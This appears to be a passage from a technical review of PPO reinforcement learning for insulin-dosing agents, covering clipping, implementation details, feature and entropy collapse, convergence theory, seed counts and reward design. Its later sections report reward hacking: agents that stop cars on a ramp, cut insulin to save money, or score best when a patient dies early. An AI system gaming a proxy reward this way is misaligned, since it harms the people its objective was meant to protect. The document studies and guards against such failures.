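Updates from other samples in the batch can also push a clipped ratio further out. Clipping therefore makes ratios less likely to leave the range but doesn't prevent it, as Tomar, Shani and colleagues concluded in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020). *KLip-PPO* (2026) calls clipping a one-sided trust region because it leaves a correcting gradient only where a ratio has moved in the wrong direction.

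The ratio is also a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an action whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, just inside the usual clipping range. If the action is "withhold insulin" while glucose is low, the agent now gives insulin in 20% of such moments instead of 1%. The KL divergence in that state is 0.18, well above the average of 0.01 or 0.05 at which OpenAI's tutorial code stops an update. The ratio for giving insulin would be 20, but clipping acts only on sampled actions, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so it has no effect on this increase if the batch contains no insulin dose in that state.

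Engstrom and colleagues measured probability ratios and KL divergence on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, using standard PPO, a stripped-down PPO and TRPO. The largest ratios went outside the clipping range under all three. This is expected for TRPO, which limits only the KL divergence, but PPO's objective is meant to discourage such ratios. The average KL divergence stayed under control in all three, at least with well-tuned settings.

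### Code details and the choice of algorithm

OpenAI's standard PPO code contains nine additions that the 2017 paper left out or barely mentioned. The code scales and clips the rewards, normalises and clips the observations, clips changes in the critic's predictions, lowers the learning rate during training, caps the size of each gradient, gives the networks special starting weights, and uses tanh activation functions.

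Engstrom and colleagues trained Humanoid and another robot, Walker2d, with every combination of the first four additions. They ran each of the 16 configurations with five seeds and its own best learning rate. PPO reached its highest reward only with reward scaling, special starting weights and a falling learning rate. They lacked the computing power to test the other five additions this way.

They then separated the additions' effect from the algorithm's. Each score below is the average reward of at least 80 agents.

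| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO, which includes the additions, beats plain TRPO, which lacks them, by 18%, 23% and 38% on the three robots. Without the additions, PPO is 2% worse than plain TRPO on Walker2d and only 5% and 15% better on the other two. The additions also raise TRPO's score on Humanoid by 76%, to well above PPO's.

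The last row seems to contradict the 2017 paper, in which PPO without any limit on the update scored worse than a random policy. Learning rates probably explain most of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues tuned them separately for each version, and the best rates without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those with it. Small steps can apparently provide much of the benefit of clipping. Engstrom and colleagues describe the difference between the clipped and unclipped versions as small, but that understates it for Walker2d, where removing the clip reduced the reward by 13% and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

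These results are from 2020, and standard libraries have since adopted many of the additions, but their results still differ. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five popular versions of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three versions beat human scores in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three better versions differed significantly from one another on nine games. The researchers traced the gaps mainly to inconsistencies in the code.

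Researchers repeated an earlier study of an algorithm other than PPO, changing only the implementation, and two of the study's three conclusions flipped. A hospital that reads "trained with PPO" in a device's documentation would therefore also need to know the library, version and settings.

### How reward clipping can hide a death

Two of the nine additions, reward scaling and reward clipping, could be dangerous in a medical agent. The code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum. It then clips the result, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. For a walking robot, these steps only keep the rewards in a convenient range.

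Suppose an insulin agent loses 100,000 points if its patient dies, as in Fox and colleagues' design, and 1,000 if the patient has a seizure. It loses about 5 points in an ordinary five-minute step, with a standard deviation of 50.

| Event | Original reward | After scaling | After clipping at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Seizure | −1,000 | −20 | −10 |
| Death | −100,000 | −2,000 | −10 |

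The designer made the penalty for a death 100 times the penalty for a seizure, but reward clipping makes the two equal during training. Apart from discounting, the training rewards then favor one death over two seizures. Worse, a full day of ordinary steps adds up to about −9.4 after discounting, so a patient's early death lowers the agent's return hardly more than surviving the day does. Clipping would remove most of the large penalty's protection against early deaths.

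Tuning won't reliably catch the problem with reward clipping, because it selects whichever clip range gives the highest score. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without its clipped objective on Hopper, the best settings included a reward clip range of −2.5 to 2.5. A designer can turn reward clipping off, but rare, huge penalties may then destabilise training. It may be better to treat deaths and seizures as separate costs with their own limits, provided the code doesn't scale and clip those costs too.

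### When the network stops telling states apart

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, using adjustable weights, to get its *pre-activation*, then passes it through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, outputs zero if the pre-activation is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's *features*. They summarize the state, and the final layer uses them to calculate the action probabilities.

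Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, tracked these features while they trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They trained the robots with both ReLU and tanh neurons, which gives eight robot set-ups. The damage built up in four steps:

1. The pre-activations kept growing. This happened in every game and every robot task.
2. The feature rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups. Feature rank is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. If it is 1, the network places every state somewhere on a single line.
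3. Neurons died. A dead ReLU neuron outputs zero for every state in the batch, so it passes on no information and no gradient.
4. When almost all the features were dead, the output depended only on constants in the final layer. The policy then gave the same near-uniform action probabilities in every state. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks.

An insulin agent in this condition would be as likely to give a large dose at 50 mg/dL as at 300.

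More passes over each batch made the damage come sooner, which suggests that PPO's reuse of data contributes to it. The critic doesn't seem to be the cause, because in the Atari game Phoenix its features still had a high rank when the policy collapsed. Moalla and colleagues also tested whether saved copies of the policy could learn to imitate a random network. Copies saved later in training did worse, and those saved around the collapse failed badly. This *loss of plasticity* explains why the agents didn't recover when training continued.

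A trust region should prevent such a change, but PPO clips each sample's probability ratio separately. This works only if an update for one state has little effect on others. It fails when the features have collapsed, because every update then affects every state.

In a simplified version of the researchers' example, a policy has a single working feature, equal to 1 before bed and 3 after a meal. In both states, the policy gives a dose with probability 0.50 and the dose has a positive advantage. With a clip range of 0.2, the gradient from each state should stop once the probability reaches 0.60. The after-meal state gets there first and its gradient stops, but the gradient from the bedtime state keeps changing the shared weights. By the time the bedtime probability reaches 0.60, the after-meal probability is 0.77. If the feature had opposite signs in the two states, making the dose more likely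 in one would make it less likely in the other.

The measurements fit this explanation. When the features were poor, the ratios below the clip range fell far below it. When the features were rich, the ratios had no clear relationship to feature quality, so Moalla and colleagues claim a causal link only around the collapse, not throughout training.

Their remedy, *Proximal Feature Optimization* (PFO), extends the trust region to the inside of the network. It adds a penalty on the change in pre-activations since the policy collected the batch:

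$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert \phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\phi_\theta(s)$ stands for the pre-activations in state $s$. The penalty uses pre-activations because dead neurons still have them, whereas their outputs are stuck at zero. PFO lowered the number of dead neurons, raised the feature rank and brought the ratios closer to the clip range. In two Atari games that had collapsed without it, Phoenix and NameThisGame, none of the runs collapsed.

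Letting the policy and critic share their hidden layers also helped in those two games, but it made things worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Sharing layers may therefore also hurt medical agents whose main reward arrives only at discharge or death. The study used small networks without normalisation layers, so larger modern networks may behave differently.

More recent work has found dying neurons in other tasks. In *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a PPO agent chose the quality of streamed video while the available bandwidth kept changing. Dead neurons accumulated, and few recovered. In *PRIME* (2026), about 40–45% of the neurons in a multi-agent version of PPO stopped responding even though the task never changed.

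Reviving dormant neurons only partly solves the problem. One variant in *PRIME* kept the share of dormant neurons at 10–18%, but its return still dropped abruptly during training. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), resetting dormant neurons kept their number near zero, but the network still lost rank by another measure on some tasks.

### When exploration stops too early

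In *entropy collapse*, the policy can still distinguish between states, but it almost always chooses the same action in any given state. PPO makes successful actions more likely, so the agent tries fewer alternatives and is less likely to discover a better one. Entropy is close to zero in this case, but the collapsed policies in Moalla and colleagues' experiments had high entropy, so a developer who watches only for falling entropy would miss that kind of failure.

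With a bell-curve policy, one bad update can make training collapse. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how a single reward for an action far from the centre of a narrow curve can make the policy jump to a region of low reward. Suppose the best dose is 1.5 units and the centre jumps to 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A dose of 1.5 or less is now at least five standard deviations from the centre, so the agent would draw one about once in 3.5 million tries, or once in more than 30 years at 288 doses a day.

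An entropy bonus is the usual defence against PPO settling too early on a poor policy, but its size is hard to choose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), PPO learned to adjust a setting of a running search algorithm. Without a bonus, PPO settled too early. The smallest bonus tested, 0.05, gave promising results, while larger ones made performance fluctuate without converging.

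Entropy can also mislead when the agent chooses doses, because the policy squashes its bell curve to fit between zero and the maximum dose. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) examines whether PPO should measure entropy before or after this step. Suppose the squashing function is the standard S-shaped one, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred at 0, about two-thirds of the doses fall between 27% and 73% of the maximum. If it is centred at 4, the same share falls between 95% and 99%. The bell curve's entropy is 1.42 in both cases, so monitoring it would not reveal that the agent was giving nearly the maximum dose almost every time.

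In October 2026, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues connected shrinking exploration to loss of plasticity in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They proved under fairly mild assumptions that as the bell curve's standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks, the gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the sharpest curvature of the objective grows about as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. Sharper curvature means only smaller steps are safe. The insulin example with the narrow curve shows the same effect for one dose.

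Grieco and colleagues tested the idea on Slippery Ant, a four-legged robot whose floor changes friction every 2 million steps, with 100 seeds. Standard PPO collapses after about 4 million steps. Earlier researchers had prevented this by penalising large weights, among other methods. Grieco and colleagues recorded how $\sigma$ changed under that penalty, then trained standard PPO with the same schedule for $\sigma$ and no penalty. This did about as well as PPO with the penalty. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ also prevented the collapse, but the agent didn't adapt well, and its reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

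The paper concludes that $\sigma$ can fully explain why the earlier remedies work. Results from one benchmark don't support a claim that strong, and the explanation can't cover agents with discrete actions, such as those Moalla and colleagues trained on Atari, because they have no $\sigma$. Resetting $\sigma$ still looks useful in practice. The researchers locked one joint of a simulated robot arm and continued training. Agents whose $\sigma$ had first been reset to its original value adapted much better than agents with an entropy bonus, and the advantage carried over to a real arm.

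A patient's response to insulin also changes, for example during illness or puberty, so a dosing agent may need to keep learning for years. But a large $\sigma$ would make its doses vary widely at random, so it would have to do its new exploring in a simulator, as the robot arm did.

### Two convergence analyses from 2026

For years, little theory covered PPO as people run it, with several passes over shuffled data. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) treat PPO as an ordinary policy gradient method that reuses its data. The first step on each batch follows the true gradient, and later steps follow increasingly biased ones. They prove that this bias is at most proportional to the distance the parameters have moved since the agent collected the batch.

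If the gradients contained no noise, then over $C$ batches with $K$ steps each, the smallest squared gradient would be at most

$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\,\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)\,R^2 G^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the initial return and the best possible one, and $R$ and $G$ are constants. More steps per batch shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Reusing data can therefore make up for a small step size, but only up to a point.

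The theorem for PPO with real, noisy data adds several terms, including $12\,T^2\,\Pi^2\,\delta^2$. $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\Pi$ limits how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to its parameters, and $\delta$ is the bias of the advantage estimates. For a day of 288 doses, $12\,T^2$ is about one million. More training doesn't reduce this term, so even a slightly biased critic makes the guarantee nearly useless. Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge" and offer the theorem as an aid to understanding.

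The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and one value of $\Pi$ that holds for every policy. A bell-curve policy breaks the last assumption because its gradient grows without limit as the curve narrows, so the theorem does not cover this form of entropy collapse. The result is also weaker than "convergence" may suggest, because a small gradient means only that training has levelled off, which can also happen when the agent has stopped exploring or most of its neurons are dead.

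The same paper identifies a flaw in how PPO estimates advantages. Generalised advantage estimation is a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Near the end of a recorded stretch, the longer estimates don't exist, and the standard code gives all their weight to the longest one that does, which depends least on the critic but is the noisiest. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and ten steps left, that estimate gets 63% of the weight instead of the intended 3%. In the insulin example, the distortion stays above 5% for roughly the last five hours of a stretch.

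Döring and colleagues' correction spreads the weight over all the available estimates, which gives the longest one 8% in this example. They tested it with 20 seeds on Lunar Lander, a game in which the last moments before touchdown matter most. The agent learned substantially faster when they applied the correction where each episode actually ended.

The correction could backfire in insulin dosing. If a patient dies, only the longest estimate includes the final surprise, so the correction cuts that surprise's effect on a dose given 50 minutes earlier to about an eighth. This does no harm if the critic already predicted the death, but critics are least reliable for rare events, so most of the blame might not be assigned to the dose that caused the death.

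*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the critic's learning in its analysis of PPO's convergence. The critic's errors distort the policy's updates, and each change in the policy makes the critic's predictions out of date. The paper's bound assumes that the policy learns slowly enough relative to the critic. It also assumes conditions that large networks may not meet, such as that the critic can represent the true values exactly and that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

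They found that a narrower clip range isn't automatically safer. For a given amount of policy change, the error from clipping is at most proportional to $(1 + 1/\epsilon)^2$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that factor from 36 to 121, because clipping discards more of the gradient. This is an upper limit, so the real error may not grow at all. Still, a developer who wants more cautious updates may do better to stop each one once the KL divergence reaches a threshold.

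### What to log and how many seeds to run

Reward curves reveal most of these failures only after the damage is done. The table lists measurements that can give an earlier warning.

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | far outside the clip range |
| KL divergence, average and worst state | a sudden rise, or a worst state far above the average |
| Entropy of the final doses, after squashing | a steady fall early in training |
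| Doses in a fixed set of test states | nearly the same dose in all of them |
| Size of pre-activations, and share of dead neurons | steady growth |
| Feature rank | a fall to single digits |
| Critic's error | a rise after the policy changes |
| Rewards before and after scaling and clipping | different harms with the same final value |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide based on training language models, recommends logging entropy from the first step, which takes two lines of code. Using fixed test states takes only slightly more work. A developer could save 20 typical situations, such as a falling reading at night or a steep rise after dinner, and check the agent's doses for them after every batch. Feature rank can be misleading as the only measure of the network's health. In *PRIME*, ordinary multi-agent PPO had a higher rank than the improved method (9–10 compared with 7) because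 noise from its dormant neurons inflated the figure.

None of these measurements shows how another run would have ended. Engstrom and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that the scores of single PPO runs on Walker2d had a standard deviation of about 600. The code additions raised the average score by slightly less than that, 557 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a run without the additions would beat a run with them about a quarter of the time.

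Smaller differences between methods take more seeds to detect. If time in range has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, a researcher needs about 16 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 44 seeds per method, and a 2-point difference takes almost 100.

Many of the comparisons behind constrained PPO used only three or five random seeds. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. With five it extends 1.2, and with ten 0.7. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that its own intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. It used ten seeds, which was practical because its simulator trains agents up to 200 times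 faster than older ones. None of the seven safe methods it tested, including PPO-Lagrangian, was best on every task.

Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum for comparing averages, but they are too few to show that training rarely produces an unsafe policy. If all ten runs stay within the cost limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 runs without a failure.

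Reporting only the best seed makes a method look better than it is. If time in range averages 65% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs will typically reach about 73%. That meets the clinical target of 70%, which most runs miss. The seed with the highest reward may also be among the worst for safety, and a favourable seed can hide other runs that break the limits, as the default seed did in *PPO-EAL*.

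A hospital would use a single trained policy, so a developer who trains ten may reasonably pick a good one. The developer then has to test it on simulated patients that weren't used to choose it, because some of its lead over the others was luck. When Grieco and colleagues moved their agents to the real robot arm, they used the median run of each method. The median run gives a fairer idea of what to expect the next time someone trains the agent, which for a medical device could be after any change to the sensor, the insulin or the code.

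## What goes wrong when the reward only approximates the patient's health?

Training can go smoothly with every seed and still produce a harmful policy. The agent maximises the *proxy reward*, which is the formula its designer wrote down, and no formula fully captures a patient's health. The *true reward* is what the designer actually wants. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one. A cost limit prevents it only if the designer foresaw the harm and chose a cost that measures it.

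### A proxy that works until an agent optimises it

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking meant to cover only rewards a sensible designer might choose. It excludes ordinary bugs, such as an accidentally flipped sign, even though these would also lead the agent to make patients worse. The definition starts from a *base policy*, which could be current clinical practice or an existing pump algorithm. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

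Even a real correlation between the reward and the true goal can disappear when a different policy chooses the actions. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, PPO controls a few cars that merge onto a highway among human drivers. The reward is average speed, which goes with short journeys when people drive normally. The trained agent stopped its car on the on-ramp indefinitely, which let the highway traffic move faster but left everyone behind it stuck.

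Spending on insulin probably misleads in the same way. A competent pump algorithm gives the most insulin when glucose is high, so in its records low spending tends to coincide with good health. If an agent aims to spend less, it gives less insulin, glucose rises, and low spending no longer indicates good health. Doctors call this confounding by indication. Sicker patients get more treatment, which makes the treatment look harmful.

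### An agent that saves money on insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the insulin case in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The true reward was a standard measure of health risk, and the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin. The base policy imitated a conventional dosing controller whose settings came from the simulator's original designers. Each PPO agent started as a copy of the base policy and trained for 50 million steps, or about 475 patient-years.

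| Training | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward only | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on state-action occupancy | −48.9 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

When trained on the proxy reward alone, the agent ended with more than eight times the base policy's health risk. It started from a competent policy, so the training caused the increase. PPO's clipping did not prevent this because it limits only the change from the previous policy, not the total change from the base policy.

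The middle rows show agents penalized for departing from the base policy. A penalty on their actions prevented the disaster but brought no improvement, and results varied widely between seeds. A χ² penalty on *occupancy*, which measures where a policy spends its time, closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and the agent trained on the true reward. Using KL divergence instead of χ² made little difference here.

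These figures are best-case because each penalised result is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A hospital that relies on a proxy may not be able to measure the true reward well enough to tune the penalty this way.

### Small changes in dose, large changes in glucose

A penalty on actions is weak because small dosing errors accumulate. Suppose the base policy gives about 0.083 units of insulin every five minutes, or 24 units a day, with a standard deviation of 0.04 units per dose. A new policy gives 10% less. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 in each state, and nobody could tell from a single dose which policy chose it. But by the end of the day, the patient has received 2.4 fewer units. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and nothing else compensates, glucose is 120 mg/dL higher than it would have been.

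The *occupancy measure* captures this difference. It is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\; a_t = a\}\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 when the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and 0 otherwise. The policy's average reward is the sum of each share multiplied by its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward under every possible reward function, including a true one that nobody has written down.

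Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between two occupancy measures with the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\Big]$$

χ² divergence increases much more than KL divergence when a new policy visits states that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose glucose under the base policy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL. If a new policy shifts the curve by 30 mg/dL, the KL divergence is 0.5 and χ² is 1.7. If it shifts the curve by 120 mg/dL, the KL divergence is 8 and χ² is almost 9 million.

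Their main theorem uses this distance to limit the harm from a proxy. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in average true reward, and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ its gain in average proxy reward. Each gain is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

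The left side is the true improvement over the base policy. The right side is the improvement on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, all divided by the correlation. To prove the inequality, Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder with variance $1-r^2$. A policy can increase the remainder only by behaving differently from the base policy, and the χ² divergence limits how much it can gain that way.

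Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy scores one standard deviation higher on the proxy. If χ² is 1.44, the subtracted term is 0.72, so the true reward must have improved by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the subtracted term is 1.2 and the bound falls to −0.25, so the patient may be worse off.

The theorem rules out reward hacking when the right side is at least zero, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent can find an improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also requires the new policy to stay within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes produces, so it doesn't cover a policy that uses a good treatment clinicians have never tried.

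A second theorem shows that, for almost every way of measuring and scaling the difference between policies, a penalty on action probabilities can't give such a guarantee. In the counterexample, the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad state it can never leave. A new policy raises that chance to 2%. The KL divergence in the good state is only 0.004, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state's share of discounted time rises from about half to about two-thirds.

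The algorithm can't calculate occupancy exactly when glucose and doses vary continuously. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train an extra network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the base policy's data from the new policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. PPO then trains on the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with that ratio. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

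### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that ORPO depends too heavily on one particular proxy and gives only a weak guarantee against other rewards that fit the same data. They found that its discriminator got too little training, so in some environments the agent still visited states that the base policy never reached. They also note that ORPO's designers tuned the penalty using the true reward, which isn't available in practice.

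Their alternative uses PPO to maximise the lowest score that any reward with correlation $r$ to the proxy could give. Suppose both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Every candidate for the true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times something uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst candidate, the uncorrelated part is lowest where the new policy spends more time than its proxy score can explain. If $g$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, its worst-case score is

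$$r\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the new formula gives 0.40 when χ² is 1.44, compared with 0.35 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. When χ² is 4, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25. The new formula is only slightly tighter in these cases.

The results for insulin dosing are similar. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the base policy had a true reward of −79.7 thousand and ORPO reached −49.7 thousand. ORPO with a better-trained discriminator reached −48.3 thousand, and the new method reached −48.2 thousand. Almost all of the new method's small gain over the original ORPO therefore came from the better-trained discriminator rather than the new objective.

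The worst-case scores differ more, at −27.5 for ORPO, −8.8 with the better discriminator and −1.7 for the new method. The new method trains on this score, so it should do best. The base policy scores zero by definition, so even −1.7 means that, under some reward consistent with the assumed correlation, the trained agent is worse than the policy it replaced.

The method also depends on the designer's guess at $r$.

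| Assumed correlation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, in thousands | −169.3 | −118.3 | −125.1 | −95.9 | −51.7 | −33.3 | −48.2 |

When the assumed correlation was 0.6 or below, the agent did worse than the base policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. This is surprising, because a low assumed correlation should make training more cautious. An agent that copied the base policy would have a worst-case score of zero, but the agent trained at 0.1 scored −318. The training must have failed to optimise its objective, so the theorem about that objective, though sound, did not protect the patient.

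Liu and colleagues chose $r = 0.9$ because it had the best worst-case score, although 0.8 gave a better true reward. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose $r$. They suggest, among other things, obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's data and measuring the correlation between it and the proxy reward. If clinicians scored 50 independent stretches of data and the correlation was 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.67 to 0.88. Scoring a sample this way seems feasible in medicine, but the clinicians' scores are themselves a proxy, and readings from the same patient aren't independent.

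### Larger networks and sudden failures

The insulin test builds on *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, the response to COVID-19, an Atari game and insulin dosing. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, as an insulin reward would if it penalised low blood sugar too lightly. Others replaced one goal with another, such as journey time with speed. One measured the right quantity over too small an area, much as an insulin reward would if it counted only daytime readings.

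Pan and colleagues then made the networks larger, by factors of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. For example, a small network merged its car into traffic, but a larger one parked it on the ramp. A hospital that pilots a small network therefore can't assume a larger one will behave like a slightly better version of it.

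All four sudden shifts came from the traffic and COVID-19 agents, which were trained with PPO. The insulin agent was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy algorithm that Fox and colleagues used. No task used both algorithms, so this isn't evidence that PPO is more prone to sudden failure.

The insulin proxy was also almost the reverse of Laidlaw and colleagues'. It measured health risk and left out money, while the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia but gave more insulin, so treatment cost more overall at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Many clinicians would call that a success, but Pan and colleagues describe the true reward from the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to pay. The two groups disagree about which quantity is the real goal, and anyone designing a reward for an insulin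 agent has to settle that question before training starts.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so random guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the COVID-19 task, one scored 45% and another 88%. A penalty on actions misses small changes that slowly add up, and these detectors may miss them too because they compare actions.

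### When an early death scores best

Even a small network can exploit some reward errors. Suppose the agent loses 1 point at every five-minute step, and death ends the episode without a further penalty. The agent scores −40 if the patient dies at step 40, after 3 hours and 20 minutes, but −288 if the patient survives all 288 steps of the day. A discount factor of 0.99 narrows the gap, but the scores are still −33 and −94.

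Fox and colleagues' penalty of 100,000 for reaching a lethal glucose level fixes this if no other single-step penalty exceeds 1,000 and, as the previous section explained, the code doesn't clip the 100,000. If the penalty at each step is at most $m$, the discounted total for staying alive is at most $m/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100m$ for a discount factor of 0.99. Any larger penalty for death makes dying the worse option.

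Kwon and colleagues instead make the penalty proportional to the number of steps left in the episode. In the example, a death at step 40 leaves 248 steps, so a penalty of slightly more than 1 point per remaining step is enough. Keeping the penalties moderate helps training, but a death at step 287 then loses the agent hardly more points than an ordinary step. The rule removes the incentive to die early but doesn't reflect how bad death is, so a designer still needs to add a separate penalty for it.

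Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, found no widely adopted reward for glucose control, so they designed their own. The agent earns 10 points for each reading from 100 to 150 mg/dL, which also gives it a reason to keep the episode going. Large doses carry a small penalty. A reading below 70 or above 200 ends the episode and costs 100 points, so a reading of 201 after dinner is penalized as heavily as a reading of 40, which is much more dangerous.

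One of Basu and colleagues' agents gave too much insulin to lower high glucose quickly, and its episodes ended in hypoglycaemia. The agent used a deep Q-network, which learns the value of each possible dose, and its inputs didn't include the insulin still active in the body. Agents that accounted for earlier doses did much better with the same reward, so the reward wasn't the main cause. A team that responds to a bad outcome by adding more penalties to the reward may therefore be fixing the wrong problem.

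### Harm that arrives too late to count

With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, harm one day later counts for 5.5% of its full size. If a dosing pattern gains 10 points this afternoon and causes 100 points of harm at the same time tomorrow, the harm counts for only 5.5 points, so the agent chooses the pattern.

A higher discount factor helps with harm on this timescale. Giving tomorrow's harm 90% of its weight would require a factor of about 0.9996. But returns would then include many more days of meals and exercise, so each dose's effect would be harder to pick out from the noise. TRPO's theoretical guarantee would also be weaker, because its constant grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and would be about 750 times larger than at 0.99. Fox and colleagues chose 0.99 and their penalty for early termination by trial on validation data, so neither number has a clinical meaning of its own.

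Even if each day counts 90% as much as the day before, harm one year away has practically no weight. To account for slow damage to the kidneys or eyes, the reward therefore has to rely on a *surrogate outcome*, a result that appears sooner, such as a high glucose reading, and stands in for the damage itself.

### How published glucose rewards can mislead

Time in range is the obvious surrogate reward for a glucose agent. The simplest version gives 1 point for a reading in range and 0 otherwise. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) reports that agents trained on this reward sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. Readings of 350 and 185 both score 0, so lowering glucose from 350 to 250 earns nothing by itself.

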